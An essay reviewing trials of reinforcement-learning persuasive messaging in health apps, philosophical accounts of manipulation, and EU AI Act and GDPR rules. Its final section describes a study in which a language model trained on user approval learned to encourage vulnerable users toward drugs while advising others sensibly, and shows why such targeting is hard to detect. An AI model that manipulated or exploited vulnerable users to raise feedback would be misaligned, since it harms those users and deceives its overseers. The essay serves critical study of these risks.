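- *Pressure* messages told them they were falling behind in it.
- *Superiority* messages told them they were doing better than the group's average.
- *Inferiority* messages told them they were doing worse than average.

In the first group, the app chose the message type at random. In the second (static tailoring), it estimated psychological traits from how people used the app. People may not expect an exercise app to do this. A structural equation model then ranked the six types for each person, and the app picked at random from the top three. In the third, a reinforcement learning policy chose the type, and the app updated the policy every day. The policy's reward depended mainly on completed plans, and partly on what people thought of the messages and how often they used the app.

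The policy's state consisted of a person's recent completion rate, app use and weekly trend. It included no personality traits, so a good result for the policy would not show that matching messages to personality works. GPT-4o did receive the estimated traits when it wrote the messages, but it received them for all three groups.

After six weeks, the reinforcement learning group's completion rate was 10.4 percentage points higher than the random group's and 6.3 points higher than the static group's. Hayakawa and colleagues give these differences in "per cent" and don't say whether they mean percentage points or relative increases, but their chi-square of 17.8 and effect size of 0.21 fit rates of about 50 and 40 per cent, which are ten points apart. If the rates had been 50 and 45 per cent, a relative increase of about 10 per cent, the chi-square would have been about 4.

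The same two figures imply about 1,600 observations, although the two groups contained only 262 people. The researchers must have counted each person's days over the last seven weekdays separately. But someone who exercises on Monday is more likely to exercise on Tuesday too, so seven days from one person provide less evidence than one day from each of seven people. If everyone had exercised on all of their days or on none, the p-value would be about 0.09 instead of 0.00002. The correct value lies between the two. The researchers report no test of the 6.3-point lead over static tailoring, which is smaller and therefore less certain.

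The analysis also covers only the 396 people who reported completing at least two plans. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but selecting people by what they did later can make the groups different again. Suppose each group contains 20 reluctant people. Those who receive random messages keep exercising now and then, but those who receive learned messages get so annoyed that they give up after one report. The researchers would then include reluctant people only in the random group's average, and the learned policy would look better because it had driven people away.

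There is no sign that this happened on a large scale. The researchers kept about 59 per cent of each group, though equal shares don't guarantee that the same kinds of people stayed. Everyone also got random messages in the first week, and many people may have made their two reports by the end of it. The researchers could largely have avoided the problem by selecting people based only on their reports from that week.

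The analysis could also have included everyone assigned to each group. If the people it left out completed almost none of their plans, the completion rates would be about 29 per cent with the learned policy and 24 per cent with random messages, and the learned policy's lead would shrink from ten points to about six.

The rates also measure reported rather than actual exercise. Since the policy earned reward for reports and for use of the app, it could have learned which messages get people to open the app and tap "done". Hayakawa and colleagues also asked people about their exercise habits before and after. About 40 per cent of the 329 who answered had moved to a higher habit stage, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers consider six weeks too short to change a habit. The paper doesn't report which types of message the policy favoured, so the policy's advantage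 may have come from messages telling people they were letting their group down.

### A policy that chose much as chance would

*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of StayWell, a 60-day text-message programme for depression and anxiety. Everyone got a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. Two of the three groups also got tips, such as breaking up a task they had been putting off. One of these groups got random tips at random times. For the other, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose the kind of tip and the time of day, with the mood rating as its reward.

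Across the three groups, depression scores fell by 25 per cent and anxiety scores by 24 per cent. These falls don't show that the algorithm worked, because people who only rated their mood improved about as much:

| Average score | Learned choice of tips | Random tips | Mood ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression before | 11.52 | 10.89 | 10.91 |
| Depression after | 8.38 | 8.39 | 8.25 |
| Anxiety before | 10.56 | 9.81 | 9.95 |
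| Anxiety after | 7.62 | 7.71 | 7.77 |

The falls in scores may not show that the texts helped, because every group got some texts and regression to the mean could also have lowered the scores. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that daily mood rating may itself be an effective treatment. Testing that would require a group that received nothing.

Depression scores fell 0.64 points further (on a 24-point scale) with the learned choice than with random tips, and anxiety scores fell 0.84 points further (on a 21-point scale). The differences among the three groups were not significant (p = 0.234 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety). The groups ended with almost the same scores, but the learned-choice group had started with higher ones, so regression to the mean probably explains at least a third of its extra improvement.

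The algorithm may have had too little data to learn from. It had 21 combinations to choose from: six kinds of tip or no tip, at three times of day. It learned from each person separately, so in 60 days it could try each combination fewer than three times on average. People in both groups received about eight tips of each kind on average, and nobody received more than 18 of any one kind. The learned policy therefore seems to have chosen the kinds of tip almost as evenly as random selection would, though it may have timed them better.

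The researchers also removed 97 people from the learned-choice group because a coding error kept them from getting the messages the algorithm was supposed to choose. With them, the group would have had 475 members, about 100 more than either of the others, even though the system was meant to keep the groups equal. The published tables show that all 378 people left in the group answered a question about their past use of mental health services, compared with 142 of the 377 who got random tips. This could have happened if the researchers added the question partway through and many of the learned-choice group joined after that, in which case the comparison was not fully random.

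Among 403 people with mild or minimal depression, tips chosen by the algorithm reduced scores by 1.18 points more than random tips did (p = 0.028). The researchers analyzed this subgroup only after seeing a disappointing main result, and the other three subgroup analyses showed no significant difference. The finding is worth testing in a new trial, but is not yet a reason to use the algorithm for mild depression.

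### Text messages for people with diabetes

In *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes* (2017), Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues gave 27 inactive patients an app that measured their walking for 26 weeks. Seven got the same reminder every week. The other 20 got up to one message a day, chosen at first by a partly random rule and after three months by a policy trained to pick messages that would get people to exercise. Their activity tended to rise under the learned policy, while it fell slightly among patients who got the weekly reminder.

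The study can't show that the learned policy's choices made the difference, because the 20 patients it chose messages for also received more messages, and more varied ones. Some messages were also untrue, including the most effective kind, which told patients they were exercising more than the average person in their group when no such group existed.

A later trial, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024), made the fairer comparison. It studied 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. One group got daily texts chosen at random, one got texts chosen by an algorithm, and one got only a weekly question about their mood. The algorithm was a *contextual bandit*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that picks the best action for the current situation without planning ahead. It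 sent each kind of message about as often as it estimated that kind to be the best. For example, if it estimated a 70 per cent chance that a message about the benefits of walking was the best one for Ben today, it would send that message with a probability of 70 per cent.

Daily steps rose by 19 per cent with the learned policy, compared with 1.6 per cent with random texts and 3.9 per cent with the weekly question. The starting points make this less impressive:

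| Estimated daily steps | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 3,197 | 3,803 |
| Random texts | 3,698 | 3,757 |
| Weekly question only | 3,480 | 3,616 |

The learned-policy group started about 500 steps behind the random group and finished 46 steps ahead, so part of its increase may be regression to the mean.

The statistical model probably overstates the certainty of the result too. It gave each person a separate starting level but gave everyone in a group the same rate of change, although one person may take up walking while another injures a knee. Ignoring such differences makes about 25,000 daily step counts look like much stronger evidence about change than 168 people can provide.

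People in the learned-policy group also got more texts. The random system sent no motivational message on 24 per cent of days, compared with 9 per cent for the learned policy. For feedback on people's steps, the figures were 20 and 6 per cent. The algorithm may mainly have learned that sending a message works better than sending none. If so, a fixed rule of texting every day would have worked about as well.

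Other trials of learned messages had no group that received randomly chosen messages. REINFORCE, for example, sent texts to people with diabetes to get them to take their medication. Its policy chose, among other things, whether the wording was neutral, positive or negative. But the control group got no messages, so the trial can't show whether choosing the wording well made any difference.

### Do language models make the difference?

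All these systems except Fujitsu's sent short messages from a prepared list. A language model can reply to what people say, which might matter more than choosing the right message from a list. Li, Balloccu and colleagues tested this in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) with a chatbot that commented on people's food diaries. The basic version used fixed templates. A second used Meta's Llama 3 model to reword the templates, and a third also offered counselling from a version of Llama 3 trained on expert-approved replies to people's struggles with food. Neither language-model feature used reinforcement learning to choose what to say.

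Of the 87 people who started, 81 completed the seven weeks. The researchers measured how far people's intake was from their goals for calories and five nutrients. Comparing each pair of versions on all six measures gives 18 tests, and one was significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. Mood did not differ significantly between versions. People with the counselling version used the chatbot on more days than people with the basic one, but that version invited them to use the counselling every Friday.

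Before the trial, 20 other people compared the original messages with the reworded ones and preferred the reworded version about 65 per cent of the time, but the better wording evidently didn't improve diets. With groups of about 27, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, of nearly 0.8 standard deviations, so a modest benefit remains possible. The counselling feature also didn't use the food diary, which was an obvious weakness. Some participants found its advice generic, and one objected that it seemed to endorse snacking.

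Language models may be more useful for helping people plan. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) had 543 people set a personal goal with one of five chatbots. People who got step-by-step guidance with feedback on what they had written set more specific goals and made better plans, but they weren't more committed to their goals and didn't have a stronger intention to act. The researchers didn't measure whether people acted on their plans.

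Personalisation can also make people less receptive at first. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. One version of the model had no personal information, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a survey. On the first day, people with the two personalised versions were less inclined to take the model's advice, by about 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a model that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. But on that day the version with summaries had no earlier conversations to use, only instructions on how to personalise its replies, so those instructions may have caused the effect.

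People became more willing to take advice from all three versions over the five days, and those with the survey-based version closed about half of their initial gap. Personalisation had no effect on self-efficacy. The conversations were about relationships, so a health coach might have different effects. Still, designers shouldn't assume that personal details will make Anna trust an app.

### The comparisons side by side

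The effects below are for the learned or personalised version relative to the comparison in the third column. The last column gives the share of each trial's participants that the main analysis excluded for any reason.

| Trial | Outcome | Compared with | Effect | Length | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armento Lee and colleagues | Daily steps | Random nudges | +147, not significant | 60 days | 43%, many for being too active at the start |
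| Armento Lee and colleagues | Daily steps | Nudges matched to a survey | +135, not significant | 60 days | 43%, as above |
| Hayakawa and colleagues | Reported completion of exercise plans | Random messages | +10.4 percentage points | 6 weeks | 41% |
| Hayakawa and colleagues | Reported completion of exercise plans | Static tailoring | +6.3 percentage points, no test reported | 6 weeks | 41% |
| Arévalo Avalos and colleagues | Depression and anxiety scores | Random tips | Falls larger by 0.64 and 0.84 points, not significant | 60 days | 25% |
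| Aguilera and colleagues | Daily steps | Random texts | Rise larger by 547, but only 46 ahead at the end | 24 weeks | 14% |
| Li and colleagues | Distance from dietary goals | Chatbot with fixed templates | No significant difference | 7 weeks | 7% |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Willingness to take advice | Model without personal information | Lower at first, then a narrower gap | 5 days | 10% |

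## When does health persuasion become manipulation?

Most of the learned policies in these trials changed behaviour only slightly, which limits the harm they can do. But an attempt to influence someone can be wrong even if it fails or makes them healthier. People who call such an attempt "manipulation" usually mean that its method is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which forces them. It leaves open whether everything in between is manipulation. Three messages of the kinds that health apps send can serve as test cases:

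- *The warning.* Anna's answers suggest that she has a prevention focus, so the app tells her, truthfully, that eating a lot of red meat raises her risk of heart disease. It doesn't tell her why it chose a warning.
- *The affirmation.* Before warning Ben about smoking, a coach asks him to write about a value that matters to him. It doesn't tell him that the exercise should make him less defensive.
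- *The comparison.* Chloe has fallen behind on her exercise plans. Her employer's app tells her, truthfully, that she is doing worse than her colleagues' average, like the "inferiority" messages in the Fujitsu trial.

### What counts as manipulation?

One long-standing idea is that manipulation *bypasses reason*. Taken literally, this covers only influences that change behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. None of the three cases would count as manipulation, because Anna, Ben and Chloe all read the words and decide what to do. But guilt trips wouldn't count either, and they are manipulative, so the literal version is too narrow.

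A looser definition of manipulation counts every non-rational influence, so it covers all three cases. The warning is supposed to persuade Anna better than an equivalent promise because it feels right to her. Ben's essay contains no information about smoking, and Chloe's rank is no evidence that exercise is good for her. But this definition is too broad, because it also implies that someone who dresses up for a job interview is manipulating the interviewer.

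Some philosophers therefore ask whether an influence makes people's reasoning worse. Jason Hanna, for example, says that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". By this test, the affirmation exercise would be acceptable if the theory behind it is right, because even though it gives Ben no reasons, it should help him reason better by accepting strong evidence and rejecting weak evidence.

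Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden influence*, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Anna can read her warning, but she can't see that another user would have got a promise instead. Ben may think that the coach is just getting to know him. Chloe can see how her employer hopes to influence her, so her message isn't manipulative by this definition. The main objection to the definition is that nagging and peer pressure can be manipulative without being hidden. One variant requires only that the influencer's intentions be hidden. That could cover Chloe's case if her company presents the app as a benefit for staff but mainly wants to reduce sick leave.

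In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as deceiving people or playing on a weakness. It isn't obvious that a prevention focus is a weakness, since regulatory focus theory treats it as one of two normal ways to pursue a goal. The app would be playing on a weakness if Anna tended to panic about her health and it had learned that panic works. In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as trying to give people faulty beliefs, desires or emotions, such as fear out of proportion to the danger or too much attention to something that hardly matters. On Noggle's account, the warning is acceptable if Anna ends up about as worried as the risk justifies. Chloe's message is harder to defend, because it draws her attention to her rank, which has little to do with whether she should exercise.

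Finally, manipulation may be *pressure* weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Chloe faces similar pressure if she thinks her manager can see her figures. Anna doesn't, because the app only describes the risk of heart disease and can't impose it on her.

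| Account of manipulation | Warning to Anna | Affirmation for Ben | Comparison for Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making reasoning worse | Only if it exaggerates | No, if the theory is right | Probably |
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless the app explains its choice | Yes, unless the coach explains the purpose | No |
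| Playing on a weakness | Only if she is prone to panic | No | Probably |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes, if she fears consequences at work |

The accounts differ most on Ben and Chloe. If manipulation is hidden influence, the coach manipulates Ben and the employer doesn't manipulate Chloe. If it is pressure, the reverse is true. Many people would probably rather be in Ben's position than Chloe's, which suggests that something besides concealment matters.

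A designer can identify the feature that people object to and ask whether it is a problem, without first defining manipulation. Anne Barnhill argues that this approach is more useful for many practical purposes. Ben's coach could answer the complaint about secrecy by explaining the exercise. Chloe already understands the pressure from her employer, so explaining it can't remove it. The employer would have to stop sending the comparisons, or at least let her turn them off and keep her figures from her manager.

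### Does tailored framing wrong people?

Someone who objects to choosing Anna's wording to suit her psychology could argue as follows:

1. The app chooses the warning because it expects a warning to change Anna's intention more than the other frames would.
2. The warning gives her no better reason to eat less meat than the other frames do.
3. To influence people without their knowledge, by means that give them no reasons, is to treat them as devices to operate.
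4. Treating people this way wrongs them, even if they benefit, unless they have agreed to it.

It follows that the app wrongs Anna unless she has agreed to tailored framing.

If the app's reward is the change in Anna's intention, it is designed to choose the warning because the warning is more effective. The claim that the warning gives her no better reason holds for the choice of wording, but not always for the choice of which consequence to mention, because people's reasons depend on what they care about. If Anna's father had a heart attack and she dreads having one, a message about heart disease addresses her own reason for changing her diet. Similarly, a doctor who talks to a runner about knees and to a grandmother about her grandchildren isn't manipulating either of them. But "You will avoid heart disease" and "You will get heart disease" concern the same consequence, so choosing the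 more effective one gives Anna no further reason to change her diet.

The comparison with devices comes from a common reading of Kant, who held that people should never treat one another merely as means. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator sees reasons as "causal levers", and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. This fairly describes a policy that earns the same reward whether Anna thinks about the evidence or panics. Taken strictly, though, the principle would also forbid a friendly tone or an encouraging word, because neither is a reason to eat lentils. It is more convincing if it covers only influences that replace or distort a person's judgement.

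Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does, so on most views it can wrong even someone who benefits from it. A common view is that manipulation counts against an action but large enough benefits can outweigh it, and few philosophers think it is always wrong on balance. Preventing a heart attack might be a large enough benefit. But the relevant benefit is how much better a tailored message works than an untailored one, and the trials so far give little reason to think the difference is large.

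Sarah Buss denies that being manipulated means losing autonomy. She argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that people value some relationships, such as romances, that involve a good deal of manipulation. But Anna can't influence the app the way lovers can influence each other.

### Four defences of tailoring

**Some framing is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify choosing a frame for its effect.** A surgeon can say that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation or that 10 per cent die, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to it after hearing the survival rate. Even a surgeon who gives both figures must put one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded train. Passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but this doesn't entitle Jones to bump a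 rival candidate out of the door. The app could avoid choosing a frame for its effect on Anna by picking one at random or giving everyone the same one.

A learned policy makes this defence even weaker, because it can find effects that no human persuader would notice. If warnings persuaded 55 per cent of anxious people and promises persuaded 50 per cent, a coach with 30 anxious clients could hardly detect the difference, but an app with 10,000 anxious users could easily detect it and then give warnings to every anxious person who joined.

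Public health campaigns already use frames, and few people object to frightening pictures of what smoking does. But everyone can see a campaign poster, so a journalist can check it and a doctor can complain that it exaggerates. Only Anna sees the agent's messages to her, and she can't compare them with anyone else's.

Designers could restore some of this openness. The Italian group's chatbot follows a decision tree and sends prepared messages, so its makers could publish both. If a language model writes a new message for each person, designers can't publish a complete list, but auditors could still read a sample.

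**The user chose the goal.** Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her into not going back. The friend seems to be supporting her decision, though it would have been better to do so without manipulation. Massimo Renzo objects that even this manipulation imposes something on her, because it doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue her own goal.

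Maalouly and Rossi argue that persuasion is a key way to foster voluntary change because designers can't impose healthy behaviour on people. But an app that can't force people may still influence them in ways that don't respect their choices. The defence also depends on what the user chose. Anna had only thought about eating less red meat. If she wanted to cut down to two portions a week, that doesn't justify two months of messages designed to get her to give it up. Repeated persuasion may also change the user's goal, which was supposed to justify the persuasion. The defence is weaker still in Chloe's case, because her employer may care about the goal more than she does.

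**People may endorse the influence.** Anna might say that only warnings work on her and that she would like more of them. This is the best of the defences, because her agreement would answer the objection rather than outweigh it. But she would have to agree in advance, because if the app asks for her approval after two months of persuading her, that approval may be a result of the persuasion.

It is also harder for Anna to agree in advance to an app that keeps learning, because nobody knows when she installs it how it will try to persuade her in week eight. Her agreement to receive "personalised encouragement" wouldn't clearly cover messages that play on her fear of dying like her father. The app could ask for her agreement again before it uses a new tactic or a new kind of information, and could let her return to untailored messages at any time.

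### Can software manipulate without intending to?

Many definitions of manipulation refer to what the influencer intends. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's the most significant account of this type. Such accounts are hard to apply to a dialogue policy that tries various messages and keeps the ones that raise its reward, because the policy could end up frightening anxious people without anyone intending it.

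Some philosophers say software can manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether a method shows people reasons to do what the influencer wants. A policy rewarded only for changes in users' intentions would meet this definition in all three cases, unless its designers had checked how the messages work. Klenk's definition therefore applies to how designers train and test an agent as well as to its messages.

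Intent is sometimes easy to identify, however. If an agent picks from a fixed list of tactics, its designers chose every tactic on the list, and the policy determines only who receives which one and when. The Fujitsu researchers, for example, must have known that their app would tell some employees they were doing worse than average.

### What should users know?

To agree meaningfully to tailored persuasion, Anna needs to know that the app is building a profile of her, what goes into it and how the app uses it. This is easier if the app asks her questions. If it asks how much she worries about illness, she knows what her answer reveals, and she can refuse or lie. She has much less control if the app infers her worries from when she opens it and which messages she ignores. If she agreed only to share her exercise plans, she hasn't obviously agreed to a personality assessment.

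The personality assessment may not be worth much, since Albers found that smokers' current states predicted their effort better than their personality did. A coach could instead openly ask Ben a few questions about today's activity.

Several experiments outside health coaching suggest that whether persuasion still works after people are told about it depends on the technique. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical form, with one option already selected, about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The preselected option still influenced people's choices when the researchers told them about it, either beforehand or afterwards with a chance to change their answers. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues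 (2025) found that political messages matched to people's personality kept their advantage despite a warning.

Affirmation appears to be more fragile. *Affirmed Yet Unaware* (Sherman, Cohen and colleagues, 2009) found that it had less effect on people who had learned that it might change how they judged threatening information. But *Self-affirmation as a deliberate coping strategy* (Silverman, Logel and Cohen, 2013) found that people who knew about the benefits could still get them if they could choose whether to do the exercise. The coach could therefore tell Ben that some people find it easier to consider a health warning after writing about something they value, and ask whether he would like to try. This would remove the secrecy and might keep the benefit.

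These experiments also bear on what counts as manipulation. Alan Strudler's description of manipulation includes changing people's behaviour by a process that works only because they are unaware of it. If Anna's warning is just as persuasive after the app explains why it chose that warning, the warning isn't manipulative in this sense. It may still be harmful, because people may be unable to resist an influence they understand. Chloe, for example, knows what her employer is doing but may still feel ashamed.

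None of the health-coaching trials appears to have compared tailored messages with and without an explanation. A trial could easily do this by showing half its users a line such as "You seem to respond to warnings, so we sent you one", with a button to change this. Disclosure may make the messages less effective, since people in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues were at first less willing to take advice from a model instructed to personalise its replies. But if a technique works only on people who don't know about it, that is a reason not to use it.

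### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* explain that the main ban applies only if a system meets all of these conditions:

- A company or other organisation sells it, puts it into service or uses it.
- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
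- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

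Manipulation need not be intentional. The Commission notes that a system may learn deceptive techniques through reinforcement learning simply because they improve its performance. The Commission also counts persuasive messages tailored to personal data as manipulative if they influence people to the point of significant harm.

That last condition exempts most health persuasion from the ban. The Commission describes a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking, and concludes that the ban doesn't apply because the long-term health benefits outweigh any temporary discomfort from quitting. Subliminal influence is the standard example of bypassing reason, so the Act permits something that counts as manipulation on almost every philosophical account. The ban therefore almost certainly doesn't cover the warning to Anna or the affirmation for Ben, even if nobody explains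 them. It probably doesn't cover the message to Chloe either, unless the shaming is likely to cause her serious psychological harm.

The outcome changes if the advice is dangerous. In another of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities to get them to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could give someone a heart attack. The ban applies even if the provider didn't intend the harm, as long as it was reasonably likely and the provider failed to take suitable precautions. Authorities normally consider how a system affects an average member of the group it targets, but they can consider its effect on particular people if the messages are highly personalised. This matters for a learned policy, which could help most users but endanger the few with heart disease.

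A second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. It also applies only when there is significant harm. It could cover an app that exploited an 80-year-old's failing memory, but it doesn't cover a tendency to worry like Anna's.

The guidelines also describe lawful persuasion. A persuasive system should explain its aims and how it works, give accurate information, and help people evaluate it and choose freely. An app that conceals why it sent Anna a warning doesn't fit this description, but that doesn't make the app illegal without significant harm. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission says that its guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

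Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law took effect in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, reports that the new bans concern intimate images made without consent and material showing child sexual abuse. These bans do not affect health coaching.

Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, one notice at the start may not be enough for people who are distressed or becoming attached to the system. But Ben can know that his coach is software and still not know that it has profiled him. Stricter duties on risk management and human oversight will apply from August 2028 to some AI systems that count as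 medical devices. These may include an app that manages depression, but not one meant only for lifestyle and well-being, though the two can be hard to tell apart.

### Data protection and other rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more relevant to tailoring itself, because it applies whether or not anyone suffers significant harm. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their health, preferences or behaviour. Estimating Anna's prevention focus from her answers fits this definition. The company must have a legal basis for this and tell her what it uses her data for.

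The GDPR gives health data extra protection by prohibiting companies from processing them unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Anna's blood pressure is health data. Her prevention focus alone probably isn't, but it could become health data if the app combined it with other answers to infer that she had an anxiety disorder. People also have some protection against fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone insurance would qualify, but choosing between a warning and a promise probably wouldn't. The app may therefore not have to explain why it sent Anna a particular message, though it still has to tell her that it profiles her.

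The GDPR also requires companies to process data fairly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this applies with or without AI, and that how such duties relate to the AI Act's bans still needs clarifying. Consumer law, which also has no threshold of significant harm, protects people from misleading or aggressive business practices. The European Commission points out that even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. Consumer law would apply more clearly to a true warning that frightened Anna into renewing her subscription than to one that changed what she ate for dinner.

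Employees are in a harder position because consent must be freely given to count under the GDPR, and Chloe may doubt that she can safely refuse her employer. The AI Act bans employers from using AI to track their staff's emotions, as Foo reports in *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*. But the ban probably wouldn't cover an app that estimates lasting traits from how people use it, because that isn't tracking emotions.

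These data protection rules may change. In October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed on their position on a proposal to simplify the rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data and still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the original proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

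## What goes wrong when an agent is rewarded for changing people?

Even if Anna understands how the app profiles her and has agreed to it, the app could still harm her. It chooses messages to raise a number, and that number can go up while her health stays the same or gets worse.

### A better score without better health

Designers can't reward an agent for preventing a heart attack twenty years from now, so they reward something they can measure this week. Training then reinforces whatever raises that measure, whether or not it helps people.

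Suppose Ben's quit-smoking coach could follow either of two policies. One proposes activities that people enjoy, such as picturing life as a non-smoker. The other proposes less popular ones, such as planning what to do when a craving comes. With invented figures, the policies might compare like this:

| Policy | Average effort (0 to 10) | Rise in the chance of quitting per point of effort | Total rise |
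|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable activities | 8 | 0.5 percentage points | 4 points |
| Practical activities | 5 | 1.2 percentage points | 6 points |

An agent rewarded for effort will learn the first policy, even though the second would add 50 per cent more to people's chances of quitting. More data would increase the agent's confidence in the wrong policy.

Two convenient measures can also disagree. Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, studied a virtual coach called Kai, which prepared people to quit smoking or vaping with occasional help from a human coach. People who had received a message from the human coach said they would be more likely to return to an unpaid programme than people who hadn't. But 87.3 per cent of those who got a message after the first session came back for the second, compared with 86.1 per cent of those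 who didn't. Payment for attending may have hidden a real difference. When the researchers trained a policy on the stated likelihood of returning instead of on effort, the resulting policy assigned human feedback in fewer and different situations. They didn't measure quitting, so it isn't known which policy was better for the participants.

User ratings are no safer as a reward. In *Chatting your way to quitting*, a study of a quit-smoking chatbot, people's ratings of the experience fell over time, probably because the novelty wore off. The researchers report that the fall did not affect the results, which included 18.6 per cent of people abstaining continuously. An agent rewarded for ratings would have tried to reverse the fall, even though it had little to do with smoking.

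Even the scale of the reward matters. Sam's ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for average effort, whereas Kai's runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for average effort. Suppose Ben reports an effort of 3 after every session. With a discount factor of 0.85, the rewards for his future reports add up to about −3.0 on Sam's scale and 1.7 on Kai's. If a designer added dropping out to the model as an end to the conversation with no further reward, an agent would gain by driving Ben away if it used Sam's scale, but lose if it used Kai's.

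To find out which policy works better, the designer has to assign people to the two policies at random and compare how many quit under each. Checking whether people who report more effort quit more often isn't enough. In the example above, effort helps under both policies, but the policy that produces more effort is still worse.

### Fear as a means to an end

The 2023 exercise study, *A theory-based and data-driven approach*, recommends making promotion-focused people less calm, because calmer readers felt less involved in the messages. This makes sense if only stated intention counts. The researchers also measured anxiety and fear, but the policy's reward depends only on intention, so the chatbot isn't penalized for causing either one.

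Anger, by contrast, makes people less cooperative. By the study's coefficients, a message that makes Anna one point less calm will backfire if it also makes her more than 0.6 points angrier. Training therefore discourages the agent from provoking reactance, but not from causing a quiet worry that keeps her reading.

If the links in the model are causal, giving people hope would involve them more effectively than unsettling them. Raising hope by about 0.4 points would increase involvement as much as reducing calm by a whole point.

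People who are already ill may be worse affected. One of the study's loss messages warns that people who don't exercise risk cardiovascular problems. The 41 patients already had such problems, and the researchers spread them across all four frames. If they received the same messages as everyone else, some of them were warned about an illness they already had. A patient could feel blamed, or start to fear any twinge during exercise. The article reports how well the network predicted the patients' intentions, but not how the messages made them feel.

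An agent may be rewarded for harming someone with an eating disorder. A person with anorexia might respond to messages about diet and exercise by deciding to eat less and exercise more. The agent would record this as a success and send more such messages. The person's consent offers little protection, because they may want this result. Nobody appears to have tested the persuasive agents described so far on people with eating disorders. Designers should screen for eating disorders before the programme starts and refer people who have them to a clinician. Since some people will hide their symptoms, the app should also avoid messages about guilt or weight, and stop encouraging anyone who reports eating very little.

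For milder distress, the designer could subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = rise in intention − *λ* × rise in anxiety

Here *λ* sets how much anxiety matters. Suppose a warning would raise Anna's intention by 0.5 and her anxiety by 0.6, while a promise would raise them by 0.4 and 0.1. The agent will prefer the promise if *λ* is greater than 0.2. But even with this penalty, the agent will choose a warning if it raises intention enough to outweigh the anxiety. If Anna has panic attacks, a rule against sending her warnings is safer.

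### Learning whom to exploit

Developers of language models can also record, at almost no cost, whether users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on such clicks from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs. Most approved of sensible advice, but a vulnerable minority approved of being encouraged to give in. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and give everyone else sensible advice, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

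Some invented figures show why this is hard to notice. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable. Sensible advice pleases 30 per cent of them and 80 per cent of other users, while encouragement pleases 90 per cent of them and 10 per cent of other users. If the model gives everyone sensible advice, its approval rate is 79.0 per cent. If it encourages only the vulnerable users, the rate is 80.2 per cent. A developer would hardly notice the 1.2-point rise, and would probably welcome it. Someone who checked 50 conversations at random would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

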